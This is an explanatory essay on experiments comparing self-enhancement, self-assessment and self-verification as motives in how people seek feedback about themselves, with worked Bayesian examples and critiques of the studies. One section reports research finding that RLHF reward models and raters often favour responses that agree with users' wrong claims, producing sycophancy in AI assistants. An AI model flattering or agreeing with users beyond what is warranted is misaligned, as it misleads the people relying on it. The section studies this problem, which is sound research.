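# Self-enhancement, self-assessment and self-verification as rival motives in feedback seeking

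## What are the motives, and how can an experiment tell them apart?

Social psychologists use three motives, self-enhancement, self-assessment and self-verification, to explain what people want to hear about themselves. They study these motives mostly through feedback seeking, which includes every way of choosing, asking for or looking out for evaluations of oneself, as when a student picks one tutor over another or an employee asks how a presentation went. All three motives often lead to the same choice, so researchers try to design experiments in which they lead to different choices.

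Self-enhancement is the motive to see oneself more positively, or less negatively. Self-assessment is the motive to learn the truth about oneself, whether it is pleasant or not. Self-verification is the motive to have one's existing self-view confirmed, meaning whatever a person believes about themselves, on one trait or overall. Dauenheimer, Stahlberg and colleagues (2002), in *Self-Enhancement, Self-Verification, or Self-Assessment?*, describe these as strivings for positivity, accuracy and consistency. They also mention a fourth candidate, self-improvement, the motive to become better at something rather than to seem or feel better.

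*Quantifying self-motives* (Gregg, Hepper and Sedikides, 2011) counts all four as motives and describes them in everyday words in a questionnaire. People rate how much they like to hear that they are a great person (self-enhancement), that they are the type of person they think they are (self-verification), that they can be a better person (self-improvement), or the truth about themselves (self-assessment).

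Self-verification is the least intuitive of these motives, because it implies that people with a low opinion of themselves will want to hear it confirmed. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth?*, give two reasons. The first is that stable self-views help people predict and control their social lives, and an event that contradicts a firm self-view makes them worry that they do not know themselves. The second is practical. Others who think too highly of someone will expect too much of them, and others who think too little of them will patronise them, so people benefit from being seen as they see themselves.

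### What experimenters vary

Valence is whether feedback is favourable or unfavourable. Consistency is whether it matches the recipient's self-view. Diagnosticity is how well a question, test or piece of feedback separates people who have a trait from people who lack it. The remark "you read slowly" is unfavourable to anyone. It is consistent only for someone who already thinks they read slowly, and diagnostic only if it is based on more than a guess.

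A researcher can build valence into the questions that participants may ask. Swann and colleagues told students that a computer had analysed their personalities, and let them pick two of six questions about each of five attributes. Three questions in each set invited praise ("What is this person's greatest asset at sports and games?") and three invited criticism ("In the area of sports, what is this person's largest problem?"). Whether praise or criticism is consistent with a student's self-view depends on what she thinks of her own sporting ability, which the researchers had asked her beforehand.

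### The two-by-two design

The basic experiment crosses two factors: people with a positive or a negative self-view receive, or choose between, favourable and unfavourable feedback. Dauenheimer and colleagues built one around assertiveness. They picked the trait after a pilot study, because roughly equal numbers of students at the University of Mannheim thought they had a lot of it and not much of it. In the main experiment 144 volunteers rated their own assertiveness, took a sham test, and learned at random that they were in the top 15% or the bottom 30% of the population. They then reported their mood, judged how accurate the feedback was, and said which further tests they would like to take. (The full design also divided people by modifiability, how far they believed their assertiveness could change.)

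An example with invented ratings shows how such a design separates the motives. Participants rate how much they want each kind of feedback, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (very much).

| Motive at work | Negative self-view: favourable feedback | Negative self-view: unfavourable feedback | Positive self-view: favourable feedback | Positive self-view: unfavourable feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement alone | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
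| Self-verification alone | 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Both, equally strong | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 |

With self-enhancement alone, favourable feedback scores four points higher than unfavourable feedback in both groups. Statisticians call this overall difference a main effect of valence. With self-verification alone, both kinds of feedback average 5 across the two groups, so there is no main effect, but the preference reverses with the self-view. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. Kwang and Swann (2010), in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy?*, use these two patterns to sort the evidence in a review of the whole literature.

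People with negative self-views, in the bottom row, appear indifferent, and an experimenter who had tested only them might conclude that neither motive was operating. The full design shows both, because favourable feedback averages 6 against 4 for unfavourable feedback, and the preference for it is four points among people with positive self-views but zero among those with negative ones. Kwang and Swann accept an interaction like this as evidence of self-verification even if nobody in the experiment prefers criticism. They reason that what counts is whether feedback matches the self-view, and that even praise can fail to match it. In one study of married couples, people with positive self-views were less intimate with spouses whose opinion of them was extremely positive. The criterion is generous, though, because a group that merely likes praise less than other people do will satisfy it.

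The direction of the interaction matters too. Swann and colleagues distinguish simple self-enhancement, in which everyone wants praise equally, from compensatory self-enhancement, in which people with negative self-views want it more because they get so little. The compensatory version would also produce an interaction, but people with negative self-views would show the stronger preference for praise. Swann and colleagues found little support for this version in the research of the time.

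### Why positive self-views are no help

The two right-hand columns of the table are identical in every row. People who already think well of themselves find praise both pleasant and confirming, so preferring it is consistent with either self-enhancement or self-verification. Only people with negative self-views have to choose between pleasant and confirming feedback.

People with a generally negative view of themselves are hard to find. Swann and colleagues asked 486 undergraduates to compare themselves with other students on intellectual ability, sport, looks, art and music, and social skills. Even those in the lowest tenth for self-esteem rated themselves above average on most of the five. But 65% of the students with very high self-esteem rated themselves below average on at least one attribute, and ratings on the five attributes correlated only weakly (about 0.2 on average). Researchers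 can therefore find a negative self-view in nearly anyone by asking about the right trait.

Researchers therefore have to measure people's self-views on the trait that the feedback concerns. A person with low self-esteem may be a confident swimmer, so praise for their swimming would match their self-view. Kwang and Swann excluded studies that paired global self-esteem with feedback on something specific, such as athletic ability, reasoning that self-verification theory makes no clear prediction in those cases.

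In the experiment with the supposed computer analysis, which used the right measure, the women asked on average for 1.30 favourable and 0.70 unfavourable answers about their best attribute, and for 0.75 and 1.25 about their worst. This is an interaction between attribute and favourability, with almost no main effect of favourability. But when the researchers had them rank the five attributes by how much they wanted to hear about each, half put their best attribute first and 55% put their worst one last. The same women therefore seemed to self-enhance when choosing which attributes to hear about, but to self-verify when choosing questions about each one.

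People who ask about their weaknesses may not be seeking self-verification. A woman who asks what her biggest problem in sport is may want to fix it (self-improvement) or simply to know (self-assessment). Swann and colleagues answer that people seek verification most where they are already certain of a self-view, whereas someone trying to reduce uncertainty should ask where they are unsure. This argument is stronger against self-assessment than against self-improvement, because a person can be certain that they are bad at tennis and still want to know what to practise.

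### Finding self-assessment

The two-by-two design can barely detect self-assessment. If the favourable and unfavourable verdicts come from equally good tests, a person who wants only the truth has no reason to prefer either and would rate every cell of the table the same. If the tests are not equally good, a preference for praise might only mean that the praise came from the better-informed source. To detect self-assessment, an experimenter has to vary diagnosticity independently of whatever else makes a test attractive. Trope and Brickman (1975), in *Difficulty and diagnosticity as determinants of choice among tasks*, separated diagnosticity from task difficulty.

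Separating self-assessment from self-enhancement takes more care, because a person who expects to do well will also choose an informative test to get the good news. Strube and Roemmele (1985), in *Self-Enhancement, Self-Assessment, and Self-Evaluative Task Choice*, addressed this by offering four forms of a test of cognitive abilities. The forms varied separately in whether success was informative and whether failure was.

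A test can be informative in one direction only. Suppose 20 in 100 able people pass a test, but only 2 in 100 less able people do. Passing is strong evidence of ability, but failing is only weak evidence of low ability, because 80 in 100 able people fail too, compared with 98 in 100 of the less able. Someone motivated by self-enhancement should like this test very much, since passing would be flattering and failing would hardly hurt. Someone motivated by self-assessment should prefer a form on which failure is as informative as success. The two motives therefore predict different choices among these four forms.

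### One writer, four offers

A student who thinks she writes badly has handed in an essay and may read one of four responses: warm praise, a harsh verdict, the result of a careful test of her writing, or advice on how to write better. If she wants to feel better about herself, she chooses the praise. If she wants her self-view confirmed, she chooses the harsh verdict. If she wants to know how well she really writes, she chooses the test result, whichever way it comes out. If she wants to write better, she chooses the advice.

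Gregg and colleagues ran something close to this. Students spent half an hour in pairs building a bridge from newspaper and adhesive tape, and then heard that experts would write summaries of their problem-solving. Each student rated how much they wanted a summary of the ways in which they were excellent, an honest assessment, a confirmation of what they already believed, and an account of their potential. (No summaries ever came.)

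Each kind of feedback the student can choose mixes several properties, so a single choice is weak evidence about motive. She may choose the harsh verdict because it sounds more honest than the praise, in which case she wants accuracy. The advice implies that something is wrong with her writing, which confirms what she already thinks. If she believed that she wrote well, the praise would serve both self-enhancement and self-verification, and choosing it would not show which motive she acted on. Researchers learn more by changing one property at a time, for instance by offering the same praise from a careful reader and from a careless one, or to students who differ in what they think of their writing.

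### Why the motives of raters matter for AI assistants

Developers of AI assistants also depend on what people like to hear. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe the usual training in three stages. Developers first tune a language model on examples of good responses. People called raters then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers use the records of their choices, the preference data, to train a second model, called a reward model, that scores each response. A larger gap between two scores means a higher predicted chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring response. Finally, developers adjust the assistant to produce responses that score highly, without letting it drift too far from where it started. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that preference data is a stand-in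 for human preferences, which nobody can write down as a formula. But each choice is a judgment made by a particular person in a particular situation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that it does not directly measure quality. A rater who picks the kinder of two responses because it is pleasant to read leaves the same record as one who picks it because it is right.

If enough raters choose responses because they are pleasant, the result can be sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than is warranted. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) scored responses to factual questions in which the user had suggested or pressed a wrong answer. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, public reward models gave higher average scores to responses that agreed with the user than to responses that corrected the mistake. Selecting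 more strongly for high scores made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that raters in three sets of human preference data chose the more validating response more often, but only by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often when the user deserved agreement. The margins also depended on who was rating and how. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the more validating response had a 23.4-point advantage among visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between responses. It had a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment, a dataset that researchers designed to capture diverse values across five countries. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the Arena voters may have picked what they liked, while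 the Community Alignment raters may have judged with values more explicitly in mind.

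## Do people choose tests that tell them the truth about their ability?

Yaacov Trope, a social psychologist, proposed in 1975 that people who can choose between tasks pick the one that will most reduce their uncertainty about their ability. His account gives no role to pride in success or shame at failure. Fukada and Koshi (1988), in *Self-evaluation of abilities*, list three predictions that follow from it. People will prefer diagnostic tasks to undiagnostic ones. They will do so whether the result would show high or low ability, at least when their self-esteem is not at stake. If they are sure of one ability but unsure of another, they will prefer a test of the one they are unsure of.

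Trope argues that people risk bad news about their ability because the damage to self-esteem is short-lived, while accurate knowledge stays useful. People who know their abilities can choose tasks of the right difficulty, take up what they are good at and develop their potential.

Before Trope, the usual explanation of task choice came from research on achievement motivation. John Atkinson reported in 1957 that people who are keener to succeed than afraid to fail prefer tasks with about a 50% chance of success. He explained this preference by the pride they expect to feel. Success on a harder task brings more pride but is less likely, so the expected pride is the chance of success multiplied by the chance of failure. That product is 0.25 when the chance of success is 50%, and 0.21 when it is 30% or 70%. But a task of medium difficulty is also often the most informative, since nearly everyone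 passes a very easy task and nearly everyone fails a very hard one, whatever their ability. Atkinson's finding could therefore also be explained by people wanting to learn how able they are.

### How much a result reveals

The diagnosticity of a test depends on two numbers: the share of high-ability people who pass it (h) and the share of low-ability people who pass it (l). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, turns these into a new belief. If p is how likely someone thought it beforehand that she had high ability, then after passing the test she should believe it with probability

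p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × l)

After failing, the same formula applies with 1 − h in place of h and 1 − l in place of l.

Suppose she starts with even odds, so p is 0.5, and takes a test that 90% of able people and 30% of less able people pass. Success moves her belief in her own high ability to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15), which is 0.75. Failure moves it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35), or 0.125. On a test that 60% of able and 50% of less able people pass, success would take her only to about 0.55 and failure to about 0.44. She would learn almost nothing either way. (The same arithmetic works for a question that people ask themselves, with answers in place of test results.)

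If someone starts from even odds that she has high ability, a test result moves her belief on average by half the gap between the two pass rates, which is 0.30 on the 90%/30% test and 0.05 on the 60%/50% one. If she is already 95% sure that she has high ability, the 90%/30% test moves her belief by only about 0.06 on average. Success would take it to 0.98, and failure, which is unlikely, would take it to 0.73. The same test therefore moves her belief about five times as far when she has no idea how able she is, which is why Trope's theory gives uncertainty such a large role.

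### Separating information from difficulty

*Difficulty and diagnosticity as determinants of choice among tasks* reports an experiment that tested Trope's explanation against Atkinson's. Trope and Brickman offered 120 male undergraduates a test of "integrative orientation", supposedly an ability to draw new information out of what one already knows, which ordinary intelligence tests could not measure, so the men had no earlier results to go by. The test came in three versions of 16 items each, with stated success rates of 70%, 50% and 30%. The experimenters also stated how often people high and low in the ability succeeded on each version, and could make any version diagnostic by varying these rates. A version would distinguish the two groups if 70% of able people and 30% of less able people succeeded on it, but not if 70% of both did. Each man said how many items of each version he would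 like to attempt, and which version he would choose if he had to complete one.

When the 50% version was diagnostic, the men chose it more often than the other versions, as Atkinson would also have predicted. But when the easier or harder versions were diagnostic, the men preferred those to the 50% version. Trope and Brickman concluded that diagnosticity is the main influence on which ability tests people prefer.

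This is good evidence against Atkinson's explanation, but self-enhancement can produce the same choices. For example, half of all people might pass each of two versions of a test. Able and less able people do equally well on the undiagnostic version, while 70% of able people and 30% of less able people pass the diagnostic one. A student who believes he is able would expect a 50% chance of passing the undiagnostic version and a 70% chance of passing the diagnostic one. He could choose the diagnostic version simply because he expects to do better on it and because passing it would be stronger evidence that he is able.

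Some psychologists think that people generally seek favourable information about themselves rather than accurate information. *Truth and Consequences* (Brown and Dutton, 1995) concluded that, contrary to common assumptions, accurate self-knowledge is not necessary, people do not seek it and most people do not have it. According to *Mindset effects on information search in self-evaluation* (Bayer and Gollwitzer, 2005), Brown found in 1990 that people look harder for information about an ability when they have reason to expect it to be favourable. If that were the whole story, people would choose diagnostic tests only to get well-founded praise. To check, an experimenter needs to see whether people want the diagnostic test even when they have no particular reason to expect a good result, or when a bad result would be especially revealing.

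### Uncertainty about ability

Trope and Ben-Yair's 1982 experiment, which Fukada and Koshi describe in detail, comes close to holding expectations constant. Cadets at an officer school took two 18-question tests, one of analytic ability and one of mental flexibility. The experimenters told them that the two abilities were unrelated, that no other test measured them, and that their teachers would not see the results. They then gave the cadets invented feedback on each question. To make a cadet fairly certain of an ability, they told him that 15 or 16 of his answers indicated a medium level, one or two a low level, and one or two a high level. To leave him uncertain, they told him that five or six answers indicated a low level, six or seven a medium level, and five or six a high level.

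The average feedback was medium ability in both cases. Only the spread differed, and the experimenters varied it separately for the two abilities. In another room, a second experimenter then offered further tests of both abilities and asked each cadet to pick 20 questions in any mixture. The less certain the feedback had left a cadet about an ability, the more questions he picked on it. When he had to choose just one test, he tended to choose the test of the ability he was more uncertain about.

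A higher expected score cannot easily explain the cadets' choices, because the feedback pointed to a medium level in every condition. Hope might explain them, since a cadet whose answers had nearly all come out as medium had little chance of learning that he was exceptional, while one with mixed results could still hope for it. Someone who follows Bayes' rule cannot expect a test to raise his opinion of himself on average, because the beliefs he might end up with average out to the one he started with. (On the 90%/30% test, he has a 60% chance of ending at 0.75 and a 40% chance of ending at 0.125, which averages 0.5.) But someone who gives good news more weight than bad could expect a higher opinion of himself. The economists Mobius, Niederle and colleagues point out that standard economic theory treats people as dispassionate Bayesians about their own ability and that social psychologists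 have questioned this; in the economists' own model, people process the information with a bias. Self-enhancement could equally predict the opposite choice, since an uncertain person might also learn that his ability is low. Self-assessment predicts the result without extra assumptions about hope or bias, so it is the better explanation here. However, the cadets had to take 20 questions on one ability or the other, so their choices show which they preferred to learn about, but not whether they would have gone out of their way to learn about either.

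People who are unsure of an ability sometimes avoid learning more about it, as Berglas and Jones found in 1978. They told students the study was about how drugs affect intellectual performance, and gave everyone a high score on a first set of problems. Some students had reason to think they had earned the score. Others had worked on problems that left them with no confidence in their answers, so the score looked like luck. Before a second test, each student chose between a drug said to improve performance and one said to impair it. Students who doubted their first score chose the impairing drug more often than those who trusted it.

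Psychologists call this self-handicapping. A student who fails after taking the impairing drug can blame the drug, and one who succeeds despite it looks more able. The cadets and these students were both uncertain, but only the students had just received a flattering score that a second test might contradict. Some of the students may also have been protecting their reputation more than their self-view. Berglas and Jones found the same pattern whether or not the students expected the experimenters to learn their second score. Kolditz and Arkin repeated the experiment in 1982 with much stricter privacy. Students in the private condition chose their drug while the experimenter was away and posted their answers in a sealed envelope. In this version, however, the impairing drug was most popular when the experimenter would know both the choice and the result.

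### When success reveals more than failure

A student who takes the impairing drug makes success on the test strong evidence of high ability and failure only weak evidence of low ability. Researchers can offer tests that already have this property. The table below compares two of them with the tests described above, for someone who starts from even odds.

| Able people who pass | Less able people who pass | Belief in high ability after success | Belief in high ability after failure |
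|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 95% | 50% | 0.66 | 0.09 |

In both of the last two rows, the pass rates differ by 45 points, and the two tests change a person's belief by the same amount on average, about 0.23. They differ in which result is more informative. On the 50%/5% test, able people are ten times as likely as less able people to pass, but less able people are only 1.9 times as likely as able people to fail. On the 95%/50% test, less able people are ten times as likely to fail, and able people are only 1.9 times as likely to pass. Someone who wants information has no reason to prefer either test, but someone who wants to think well of herself should much prefer the 50%/5% one.

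The 50%/5% test is also much harder, which complicates the comparison. If half of all people are able, 27.5% will pass it, against 72.5% for the other test. A simple pass/fail test can't avoid this, because the overall pass rate and the gap between the groups together determine how revealing each result is. Trope avoided the problem by using scores. He showed people the ranges of scores that high-ability and low-ability people get on a task, and varied where the two ranges overlapped. If they overlap only at the bottom, a high score is revealing and a low one is not, and the reverse is true if they overlap only at the top. When the ranges overlap almost completely, no score reveals much, and when they overlap very little, every score does.

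In an experiment published in 1980, Trope used such ranges to describe nine versions of a game of hand-eye coordination. Players had to keep a control on a moving target for two minutes, and their score was the time they stayed on it. High scores could be of high, medium or low diagnosticity, and so could low scores, in every combination. Trope presented the study to students as research on what potential customers thought of the game, and asked how much they would like to play each version. Their ratings rose with the diagnosticity of high scores, which either motive would predict, but also with the diagnosticity of low scores.

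Expecting to do well does not easily explain why people were attracted to versions of a test on which a low score would be good evidence of low ability. A student who was sure of a high score would have had no reason to care what a low one meant, and a student who was less sure, and wanted to protect a good opinion of herself, would have wanted low scores to mean as little as possible.

But Fukada and Koshi note that the students' self-esteem was not at much risk. Few students have any self-esteem invested in a computer-style target game, and these students did not expect to have to play it, so they could safely express interest in a revealing failure.

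### People with something to lose

In 1986, Michael Strube and four colleagues gave students more reason to care about the result by using a test of general cognitive ability and telling them in advance that they would take it. They varied the test's difficulty and how much high and low scores would reveal about ability. The students again preferred forms with revealing high scores and forms with revealing low scores, and they liked forms with both best. This held for both their ratings and the form they chose to take.

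Self-enhancement may have had some influence on students' choices. They were more inclined to choose an easy form when high scores were revealing, as one would expect if they wanted a success that counted. But they were also more inclined to choose an easy form when low scores were *not* revealing. Self-protection explains this less well, since people have most reason to want an easy test when a failure would count against them.

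Strube and his colleagues also checked how diagnostic the students themselves thought the forms were. The largest group chose the form they believed was most diagnostic, significantly more often than chance would predict. Some students chose a form that would hide low ability, but half of them believed it was diagnostic, so they may have misread the description while looking for information rather than been self-enhancing. The other half chose it even though they did not think it was diagnostic. Fukada and Koshi conclude that self-assessment predicts the choices better than self-enhancement does, even when self-esteem is at stake, but they accept that some people choose tests to protect themselves.

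Strube and Roemmele had already tried to identify those individuals. They measured people's self-esteem and their tendency to use self-protective strategies before letting them choose among the four forms of the cognitive test. People with low self-esteem and self-protective habits preferred the flattering form, on which success was revealing but failure was not. People without self-protective habits preferred the form on which both results were revealing, whether their self-esteem was high or low. People with high self-esteem and self-protective habits had no clear preference between these two forms, although Strube and Roemmele had expected everyone with high self-esteem to choose the fully informative one.

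Low self-esteem on its own therefore did not make people avoid diagnostic tests. People with low self-esteem but no protective habits chose a test on which failure would have been hard to explain away, which is evidence against the idea that people choose diagnostic tests only when they expect to do well. This evidence is limited, however, because someone with low self-esteem may still expect to do well on a cognitive test.

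Bayer and Gollwitzer measured the more relevant belief by asking 52 students at a German university to rate their intellectual capability against that of other students. They compared the 18 students who rated themselves highest with the 18 who rated themselves lowest. Half of the students first weighed the pros and cons of a personal decision they had not yet made, and the other half planned how to carry out one they had made. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how interested they were in learning the answer to each of eight questions about themselves from a new test. Four questions concerned strengths and four concerned weaknesses, and half of each kind were diagnostic of intellectual capability. Among the questions about weaknesses, "Do I have difficulties in understanding complex problems?" was diagnostic, and one about trouble with punctuation marks was not.

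Students with a low opinion of their intellect clearly preferred the diagnostic questions. Among those who had been weighing a decision, average interest was 4.86 for diagnostic questions and 3.36 for undiagnostic ones. Among those who had been planning, it was 5.36 and 3.19. These students also preferred hearing about strengths to hearing about weaknesses, but this preference was smaller among those who had been weighing a decision (4.52 against 3.69) and not significant among those who had been planning. Students with a high opinion of their intellect were equally interested in diagnostic questions about strengths and about weaknesses after weighing a decision, but preferred to hear about their strengths after planning.

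An expectation of praise cannot explain all of this, because the students with lower self-views preferred diagnostic questions just as clearly. However, the comparison is small, with about nine students in each group, and the diagnostic questions may have been chosen partly because their topics were more interesting. Most people would rather know whether they find creative solutions than whether they talk fast, which was one of the undiagnostic alternatives. The students with lower self-views also did not think particularly badly of themselves. On average they placed only slightly more than half of their fellow students above them, so they had reason to expect a roughly average result.

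## What do people ask themselves when they reflect on who they are?

In the experiments on ability tests, other people wrote and scored the test. People who wonder whether they are kind or trustworthy usually come up with the questions themselves and then answer them, so they can go easy on themselves both in what they ask and in how they answer. In *Assessment, enhancement, and verification determinants of the self-evaluation process*, Sedikides (1993) used this kind of self-questioning to compare self-assessment, self-enhancement and self-verification in six experiments.

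Participants had to find out whether they had a particular personality trait. They picked questions to ask themselves from a larger set, then answered each yes or no. The traits were positive or negative, and either central or peripheral, meaning roughly important or unimportant to how people see themselves. *Self-Enhancement and Self-Protection Motivation* (Sedikides, Skowronski and Gaertner, 2004) gives a sample question for each kind of trait.

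| Kind of trait | Example | Sample question |
|---|---|---|
| Central positive | Trustworthy | Do my friends and family confide their problems to me? |
| Central negative | Unkind | If someone with full hands asked me to open a door, would I ignore them? |
| Peripheral positive | Predictable | Do I have a daily routine? |
| Peripheral negative | Complaining | Do I exaggerate problems? |

The questions varied in diagnosticity. Suppose that 40% of unkind people but only 5% of kind people would honestly answer yes to the question about the door, while 50% of unkind people and 40% of kind people would honestly say that they sometimes forget a friend's birthday. (The figures and the birthday question are invented.) The door question is then much more diagnostic than the birthday question. If a student thinks there is a 10% chance that she is unkind, Bayes' rule says she should raise that to 47%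 if she answers yes about the door and lower it to 7% if she answers no. For the birthday question, a yes should raise it only to 12% and a no should lower it only to 8%.

Sedikides also considered the questions' confirmation value, or how far the answers confirm that a person has the trait. Answering yes to the door question confirms unkindness, while answering no counts against it. The diagnosticity of the questions people choose therefore shows how much they are willing to find out about themselves, and the confirmation value of their answers shows what they conclude.

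### What each motive predicts

Someone who wants the truth should choose the most diagnostic questions available, whether the trait is flattering or not. Someone who wants to feel good should choose highly diagnostic questions about trustworthiness, where she expects to do well, and weakly diagnostic ones about unkindness. The student in the example has about a 1 in 12 chance of answering yes to the door question and having to think much worse of herself. If she asks about birthdays instead, she runs almost no risk of this.

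The main predictions from self-verification concern how people answer their questions about themselves. Sedikides and his colleagues reason that people who want to confirm their self-views should confirm central traits equally often whether the traits are positive or negative. People are usually surer of their central traits than of their peripheral ones, so self-verification should lead them to ask more about the central traits, and self-assessment more about the peripheral ones.

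| Motive | Diagnosticity of questions about central traits | Answers about central traits | Traits that attract more questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | High for positive and negative traits | Whatever is true | Peripheral |
| Self-verification | No clear prediction | Confirm positive and negative traits equally | Central |
| Self-enhancement | High for positive traits, low for negative ones | Confirm positive traits, deny negative ones | No clear prediction |

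Self-enhancement should matter less for peripheral traits, because a bad result on them does little harm. Sedikides and Gregg (2008), in *Self-Enhancement*, illustrate this with a remark by William James, who was mortified if others knew more psychology than he did but content to know no Greek.

### What people chose and what they answered

Participants chose more diagnostic questions about central positive traits than about central negative ones. They also readily confirmed behaving in ways typical of the positive traits and firmly denied behaving in ways typical of the negative ones. Both results fit self-enhancement. Participants asked themselves more questions about central than about peripheral traits, which fits self-verification better than self-assessment. Sedikides concluded that self-enhancement was the most powerful of the three motives in this task, with self-verification second.

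The number of questions people ask is the weakest evidence among these results, because people have other reasons to ask more about central traits. Most people care more about whether they are trustworthy than whether they have a daily routine, and Trope's argument that accurate self-knowledge is useful would apply most to the traits that matter most. A person motivated by self-assessment could therefore also ask mainly about central traits, even though she is already fairly sure of them.

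The answers are also hard to interpret because nobody compared them with the students' actual behavior. A student who says she would not ignore someone with full hands at a door may be flattering herself, but she may also be right.

The choice of questions is better evidence. A student who is convinced that she is kind, and wants to confirm it, has no reason to avoid a strong question about unkindness. She expects to answer no, which would confirm her view more firmly than answering no to a weak question. She might skip the strong question because the answer seems too obvious, but then she should also skip strong questions about trustworthiness, and participants chose those. Self-protection explains the difference more easily.

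Another possible explanation is that people may test any idea about themselves, flattering or not, by looking for questions to which they can say yes, without trying to protect their self-image. Someone testing whether she is trustworthy will find plenty of strong questions. If she tests whether she is unkind, she will find mostly weak ones, because the only unkind things she can admit to are things that nearly everyone does, such as forgetting birthdays. She would then choose the same questions as a self-enhancer.

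Trope's participants could not know how they would score on the tests he offered, but people who choose a question about their own behaviour can often guess the answer beforehand. Their choice of question may therefore reveal less about what they want to discover than about what they already believe and would like to dwell on.

### The missing self-views

Kwang and Swann, who later pooled the studies that compare self-enhancement with self-verification, object that some of the field's most prominent reviewers cite this one article as definitive evidence that self-enhancement is the dominant motive. But five of the six experiments did not measure participants' self-views. Kwang and Swann point out that Sedikides had conceded this in the original article, writing that an adequate test would need participants' existing positive and negative self-views to be "at stake during the self-evaluation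 process".

How serious this is depends on what counts as a central negative trait. To pick central traits for some later experiments on reflection, Sedikides, Horton and Gregg (2007, *The Why's the Limit*) had 65 students rate 24 adjectives for how well each described them, how positive it was, and how important it was to have or not to have. To qualify, a positive trait had to be among the four highest on all three ratings, and its opposite among the four lowest. Three pairs qualified: honest and dishonest, kind and unkind, and trustworthy and untrustworthy.

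Most people consider it very important not to have the central negative traits chosen in this way, and are confident that they lack them. Such a trait is central to their self-view only in the sense that its opposite is. In the first of the 2007 experiments, students who had not been reflecting on themselves rated how much they had the central traits on a scale from 1 to 15. Their ratings averaged 13.09 for the positive traits and 3.03 for the negative ones.

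The sample traits from the 1993 task also include trustworthy and unkind. If those participants saw themselves in much the same way, nearly all of them had a positive self-view on every central trait, so denying that they were unkind both confirmed their self-view and flattered them. The prediction that self-verifiers will confirm positive and negative traits equally often makes sense only for people who think they have both.

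In the one experiment that did measure self-views, Kwang and Swann report an effect of r = .50 for self-enhancement and r = .46 for self-verification. Here r measures the strength of an effect, from 0 for no effect to 1 for a perfect relationship. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in people's responses that goes with the effect, which is 25% for self-enhancement and 21% for self-verification. Kwang and Swann call the study "absolutely inconclusive" on which motive dominates, which seems right, since a gap of .04 is far too small to support a ranking. The experiment is still good evidence that self-enhancement exists, because .50 is a large effect by the standards of social psychology, and it is nearly as good evidence for self-verification.

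The criticism does much less to weaken the comparison between self-enhancement and self-assessment. People who want the truth should prefer strong questions whatever they already think of themselves, so the researcher doesn't need to know participants' self-views to see that they avoided strong questions about their faults.

Sedikides has since described the results more modestly. In 2004 he and his colleagues still presented them as showing that self-enhancement is stronger than either of the other motives. The year after the criticism, Gregg, Sedikides and Gebauer (2011) wrote in *Dynamics of Identity* that each of the three motives can sometimes overpower the others. They cite the 1993 experiments as a case in which people put self-enhancement first, alongside work by Trope in which self-assessment came first and work by Swann in which self-verification did. The experiments support this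 claim better than they support a general ranking of the motives.

### Remembering feedback about oneself and about Chris

Later experiments by Sedikides and Jeffrey Green dealt with some of these problems, though they measured what people remembered instead of what they asked themselves. In work published in 2000, which Sedikides and colleagues summarise, participants read a list of behaviours that a personality test had supposedly predicted. Some behaviours were flattering, such as keeping a promise to friends, and some were not, such as often lying to one's parents. Half of the participants read a list about themselves, and the rest read one about someone called Chris. The researchers then asked them, without warning, to write down as many behaviours as they could remember.

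Participants remembered negative behaviours on central traits less well when the behaviours were supposedly their own than when they were Chris's. This is contrary to self-assessment, which predicts that people will remember serious criticism of themselves especially well because it unsettles them and they go over it repeatedly. The comparison with Chris shows that such behaviours are not simply hard to remember, but it does not rule out self-verification. Most people believe they are trustworthy, so a prediction that they often lie contradicts their self-view, whereas participants had no settled view of Chris.

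Sedikides and Green therefore ran a version in 2004 with people who had described themselves as either trustworthy and kind or untrustworthy and unkind. If people remember what confirms their self-views, the second group should have remembered the negative behaviours better. Instead, participants remembered positive behaviours better than negative ones, which Sedikides and his colleagues take as evidence that self-enhancement is stronger.

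This is closer to the test that the 1993 article called for, but it has weaknesses too. Few students think of themselves as unkind. In the 2007 experiment, students who had not been reflecting gave negative traits an average rating of 3.03 on a 15-point scale, with a standard deviation of only 0.85, so hardly anyone can have come near the middle of the scale. The people with "negative" self-views in the memory experiment may have thought badly of themselves only in comparison with other students. By Kwang and Swann's criterion, self-verification would also show up as a smaller memory advantage for positive behaviours among people with negative self-views, even if positive behaviours were more memorable on average. Kwang and Swann left this experiment out of their calculations because they did not have enough data to calculate its effect sizes.

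### Asking why

Sedikides, Horton and Gregg distinguish between asking whether one has a trait, which they call descriptive introspection, and asking why one might or might not have it, which they call explanatory introspection. In their first experiment, 44 students wrote down reasons why they might and might not have each of three central traits, which were positive for half of the students and negative for the other half. Another 44 students listed uses for a spoon, a brick and a briefcase. All 88 students then rated themselves on either the positive or the negative traits.

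Students who had looked for reasons thought slightly less well of themselves. They rated themselves 12.20 on the positive traits, against 13.09 for the students who had thought about spoons and bricks. They also rated themselves higher on the negative traits, at 3.68 against 3.03, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups still saw themselves very favourably, so looking for reasons reduced self-enhancement but did not come close to removing it.

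The students also labelled each of their reasons as confirming or disconfirming the trait. On average, 73% of the reasons about positive traits were confirming, compared with only 38% of those about negative traits. This resembles the pattern of yes and no answers in 1993. But the 38% shows that people can find evidence against themselves when asked. One student, for example, recalled lying to their parents about where they went at night.

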